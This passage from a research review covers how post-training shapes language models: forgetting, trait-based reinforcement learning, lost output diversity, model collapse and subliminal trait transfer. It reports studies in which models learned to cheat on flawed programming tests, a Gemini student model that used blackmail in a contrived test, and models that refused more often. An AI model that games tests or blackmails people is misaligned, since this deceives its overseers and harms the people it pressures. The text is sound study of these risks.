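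*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the original claim more directly. On one data set, a larger divergence on the training data went with more forgetting, but on another it often went with less. Each comparison covered only six cases, so neither pattern is firm. Divergence on the new task is a useful warning sign, but developers still need to test the old abilities directly. They can also mix old examples into the fine-tuning data. In the simplified model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), this prevents the old behaviour from disappearing, and the share of old examples determines how much of it remains.

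### Conduct, writing and judgement

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) tested whether training a model to behave well, for example by being honest and suitably cautious, carries over to other tasks. A language model wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, with each conversation designed to test one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or willingness to accept correction. Each conversation had its own grading criteria, since no answer key can determine whether a reply was honest or suitably cautious. These conversations made up 5% of a reinforcement learning run, and a comparison model trained on ordinary data alone with the same amount of computation.

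The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. Good conduct also carried over from one field to others. When all the added conversations concerned health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Another model, trained without health or science conversations, improved on health tests, including some with criteria written by physicians.

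The improvement depended on which behaviour was rewarded, not just on the conversations. Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly when Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the traits, but none did when they kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

The study leaves several grounds for doubt:

- The tests may measure the same traits as the training. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and consider it part of their hypothesis, but it means that the study shows honesty spreading to new situations, not good conduct producing other abilities.
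- The model refused more often: in 23.9% of replies on the conduct tests, up from 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. Refusals don't explain the whole gain, since it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.
- The gain was smaller on realistic material. On the 16 tests drawn from real use, it averaged 3.6 points.
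- The error bars cover differences between test samples, not between training runs. The trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on software repairs, a surprising benefit from conversations about conduct, so part of its lead may come from chance differences between runs. Several versions of the trait training improved conduct, however, which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

The model also resisted later attempts to train it to give bad medical advice, and its behaviour on other subjects worsened much less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning could produce the same resistance.

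Training on mathematics can raise a model's scores for open-ended answers without making it much better at reasoning. Ren and colleagues tested this with AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, and had a reward model score the answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base on full mathematical reasoning raised its average score from 0.53 to 1.42. Fine-tuning it on only the tidy final write-ups of the same solutions raised the average to 2.11. Yet the write-ups raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition only from 14.7% to 17.0%, while the full reasoning raised it to 66.0%. The reward model apparently gave higher scores to clearly presented answers.

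DeepSeek-R1's results fit this interpretation, since its AlpacaEval score rose much more when reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness than when it mainly targeted reasoning. AlpacaEval is a poor measure of research judgement or conceptual argument, where a reply can be clear and pleasant but miss the decisive objection. None of these studies tested either skill, so their gains in mathematics are weak evidence that those skills would improve too.

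A developer can train directly on rare excellent examples, as Meta did with images for Emu, or on a judge's comparisons, as Anthropic did for its auditor. Neither experiment tested whether the training carried over to writing or conceptual argument.

The hidden-ability study suggests that the result for essays would depend on why good ones are rare. If the model can write well but usually produces a safe, generic essay, a few dozen excellent examples might change its default. If its good essays are lucky combinations of points that it cannot assess, imitating them may teach it only their style. An expert would also have to read many ordinary essays to find each excellent one. To test what the model learned, readers who did not choose the examples should compare its new essays with its old ones on unfamiliar topics, without knowing which is which.

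## Lost variety, unwanted traits and learned cheating

When a developer trains a model on an answer because it is correct, the model also learns the answer's length, tone and method, whether or not these helped make it correct.

### How selection spreads a trait

Let S mean that the verifier accepts an output, and T that the output has some trait, such as a confident tone. The share of accepted outputs with the trait is P(T and S)/P(S). Subtracting the trait's share of all outputs gives

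$$P(T|S) - P(T) = \frac{P(T \text{ and } S) - P(T)\,P(S)}{P(S)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,S)}{P(S)}$$

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait pass more often than others, and zero if they pass equally often. Selection therefore spreads only traits that are positively correlated with passing, apart from chance differences in a small sample.

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs have a trait, and these outputs succeed 4% of the time while the rest succeed 2% of the time. Among 10,000 outputs, the 1,000 with the trait yield 40 successes and the other 9,000 yield 180. Selecting only the successes raises the trait's share from 10% to 18% (40 of 220). If the trained model reproduces that share and the two success rates stay the same, a second round raises it to 31%. Each round doubles the odds of the trait because outputs with it succeed twice as often, so after five rounds it would appear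 in 78% of the selected outputs.

Successful training raises both success rates, which weakens the effect. If they reach 80% and 75%, the next round multiplies the odds by only 1.07. Large shifts are therefore most likely while successes are still rare.

A trait can also spread without helping on any problem. For example, if a model gives short answers to easy problems, and easy problems supply most of the successes, short answers will dominate the training set. Developers can detect both effects before training by comparing how often a trait appears in accepted and rejected answers, first among answers to the same problem and then across the whole set. Because S means that the verifier accepted the answer, a style that gets wrong answers accepted spreads in the same way as one that helps.

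### Fewer ways to be right

Perfect filtering would preserve the proportions among correct solutions, but real training tends to favour the common ones, partly by chance. If one correct solution in 20 uses an unusual method, there is a 60% chance that none of ten kept solutions will use it. The next round then starts from a model less likely to use the method, unless examples from other problems preserve it.

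Common solutions also gain ground when samples are unlimited. Imagine that each possible answer has its own adjustable score, which determines its probability π. If training follows the direction that raises the success rate p fastest, the ratio between two correct answers a and b changes as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} \;\propto\; \big(\pi(a) - \pi(b)\big)(1-p)$$

Reinforcement learning draws new samples from the updated model at every step, so the more common answer's lead compounds as long as the model still makes mistakes. The formula is only a rough guide to a real network, where answers share weights, but *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also finds that GRPO concentrates on the dominant correct solutions. The reward depends on the total probability of a correct answer, regardless of how that probability is divided among the correct answers.

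In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of variety at each stage of training in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the remaining variety as a percentage of the base model's.

| Olmo 3 version | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
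|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | 93% |

Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teachers, and lost most of its variety during that training. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some variety after further fine-tuning on data from more sources. RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning preserves variety, because the RL-Zero models had improved so little. They scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

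Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval, compared with 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions. On a story-writing task, 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, while those from the trained Think and Instruct models contained about 2.6. A judge model still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The trained models are therefore better for a reader who wants one story, but may be worse for someone looking for an unusual idea among many drafts.

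Less variety also reduces the benefit of extra attempts. On HumanEval, Think scored higher than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% to 98.2%). On a set of algebra problems, RL-Zero and a version of Think with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied as that version's, and majority voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think version.

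### Keeping rare solutions

Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers with different training, but add that this may only slow the loss, since Think and Instruct ended at similar levels. Developers can also vary the problems. In *Beyond Pass@1*, a 2025 study, the model used its own correct solutions to write new versions of the training problems with the same answers. This raised pass@32 by 18.3 points on AIME 2024 and 22.8 on AIME 2025. Developers can also bring back the best answers from earlier rounds, as Meta did when Llama 2 got worse at rhyming. This protects skills that the latest model no longer shows.

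Other remedies change what the training penalises. Many reinforcement learning methods use the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's outputs, to limit how far a model moves from its original version. Suppose the original model uses method A 90% of the time and method B 10%. If training eliminates B, the reverse divergence is only 0.105 nats, while the forward divergence, which averages over the original model's outputs, is infinite.

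*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) therefore proposes the forward divergence, or something between the two, as the penalty. As *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes, a model that covers every good solution usually also keeps some probability on bad ones. This drawback may be avoidable, since *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which such alternative penalties improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

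*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that simply rewarding randomness makes answers less accurate. Its method encourages variety only among correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* goes further and aims to make all correct solutions equally likely. That suits mathematics, but a developer who wants readable code would want a clear program to be more likely than a clumsy but correct one.

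### Model collapse

Loss of variety through selection resembles model collapse but has a different cause. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation of models trains indiscriminately on the previous one's output. An item with probability q is missing from M random samples with probability (1 − q)^M, which is about 37% when q = 1/M. If each model copies its sample exactly, a missing item never returns, and eventually only one item remains. Each item's chance of being the last one equals its original share, so a mistake is as likely to take over as an equally common correct answer.

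Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. Later generations predicted the real text less well and sometimes wrote text the first model would never have produced. The damage was minor when each generation also trained on 10% of the original text.

Selection can reverse the decline. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it on its own images for 40 rounds. The images deteriorated badly without a verifier to filter them, but became clearer than at the start when one was used. Yi and colleagues also prove, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering draws the model towards the assumptions built into the verifier, so early gains can stall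 or reverse if the verifier is biased. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that biased selection can itself lead to collapse when real data are scarce.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that never mention it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

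1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student trains on the remaining sequences, without the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to teacher and student having the same starting weights. A simplified version of the argument supposes that a small change Δ to those weights produced the teacher. Let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on number sequences respond to small weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ, and a first step of imitation moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. Since

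$$\Delta^{\top}(J^{\top}J\Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

that step never points away from the change that made the teacher love cats. The argument does not apply to a student with different starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between such models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, October 2026) found that transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a starting point, but can happen even when they don't. They trained thousands of small students on filtered numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with controls whose teachers had none. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students above every control.

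| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia 160M) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models. Only 5–36% remained in OLMo, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must have mattered more there.

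On-policy distillation transmitted preferences more consistently and with less training, even though the student wrote all the text. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a starting point gave no consistent advantage. Most of the signal came from the teacher's probabilities for animal words, so removing mentions of animals from the text was not enough to stop the transfer.

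The number-sequence effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues raised a Qwen student's rate of naming wolves from 9% to 50%, but only when the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without a system prompt, the rate was 13%. The effect appeared when they used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights of a much smaller model, so its dependence on LoRA probably varies.

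A model that trains on its own recent outputs has no separate teacher to inherit traits from. The risk is greater when the teacher is a specialist or a specially prompted copy, because it can start from the same weights as the student but have since acquired traits the student lacks.

### Gemini traits that survived filtering

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal report from June 2026, examined three unwanted traits in Gemini. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and used blackmail in a contrived test. A companion report, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, had traced most of Gemini's safety-related traits to its original training and fine-tuning rather than to reinforcement learning.

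The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training set, using answers from a different teacher model each time. The student doubted dates and blackmailed when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These traits largely disappeared when it was trained on Olmo's original answers, or on answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. Distress fell when the prompts changed, regardless of which model supplied the answers, so it probably had a different cause.

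They then looked for the examples that caused the two traits. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, an answer mentioned a date, and for 540, an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the date prompts removed the doubts about dates, and doing the same on the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Dropping these prompts altogether had almost no effect on either trait.

Replacing an answer gives the student an example of another way to behave, while deleting it means the student can learn only from the remaining Gemini answers. Those answers may contain milder forms of the trait, or may suggest the kind of assistant that would have it. Google DeepMind could not determine which explanation was right. Blackmail was especially hard to isolate, because using Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts that involved refusals increased blackmail.

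The report presents its results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The October experiments weaken that argument. A better argument is that the student's traits did not simply match its teacher's, since the student blackmailed more but doubted dates less. The result is useful to developers even without an explanation, because they can try better answers to the same prompts when filtering fails.

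### Cheating learned from honest answers

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, published in 2025, tested whether a model can learn to cheat from examples that contain no cheating. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several visible tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write code that returned the wrong value for that test's input. A system prompt encouraged this, and the model cheated 28% of the time.

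The researchers drew ten answers per problem using prompts that encouraged cheating. They kept only honest answers, which they checked with a judge model and by hand, leaving 146 examples. They then removed the encouragement from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before. When they left the encouragement in the training prompts, fine-tuning on the same answers made the model cheat less.

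The researchers attribute the increase to the reasoning that came before the honest code. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noticed that one was wrong. In one example, the model had to return the smallest of three numbers and saw that a test expected 20 for 10, 20 and 0. It considered working around the error, then wrote the correct function. Training on that answer rewards the honest code, but it also teaches the model to think about gaming the tests without being asked.

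Filtering could not fix this because most of the change came from the prompt used for sampling. Its encouragement made thoughts about the tests common even in honest outputs. A developer who collects successes with a hint and then removes the hint faces the same risk. They should compare the kept answers with what the model writes under an ordinary prompt.

Subliminal learning does not fully explain the result. The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples, and every one cheated more than when the encouragement stayed in the training prompts. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often before training, still cheated less after it. Honest examples can therefore reduce cheating in a model that already cheats often.

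The experiment covered one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers did not test their explanation directly by training on the code without the reasoning. They also doubt that this mechanism is why leading models cheat today. Imperfect verifiers that accept cheating are a more obvious cause.

### How often repeated training amplifies a trait

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that an unwanted trait usually does not grow with each round of self-training, although these cases might suggest that it would. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits: mystical bliss, harmful advice, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, flattery, contempt for humanity or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. In each cycle they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original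 model on the previous model's outputs.

The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 by the fourth cycle or later. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs when the models trained on documents. It was also rare with chat answers, where a tiny change could reverse the result. For example, superstitious optimism grew with 24 starting examples but faded almost to nothing with 26. With enough data, traits could persist for at least 20 cycles without growing.

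Models that did amplify a trait usually became less coherent, which a developer would notice quickly. One optimistic model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

The main exception was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues trained the latest model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, without returning to the original weights. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers often remained coherent. Restarting each cycle from the original weights prevented this growth in nearly every setting.

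The fine-tuning runs did not select outputs for success, so the covariance in the formula was zero and there was no reason to expect steady growth. The runs are good evidence that imitation alone seldom amplifies a trait, but they do not test filtered fine-tuning. With filtering, restarting from the original weights might not stop a trait from growing, because the selected examples carry it into the next round.

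How much a trait spreads under selection depends on how strongly it is linked to success. If outputs with the trait succeed only a tenth more often than others, three rounds raise its share from 10% to 13%, and reaching 90% would take about 46 rounds. Most expert iteration stops long before that, while reinforcement learning can continue for thousands of smaller steps.
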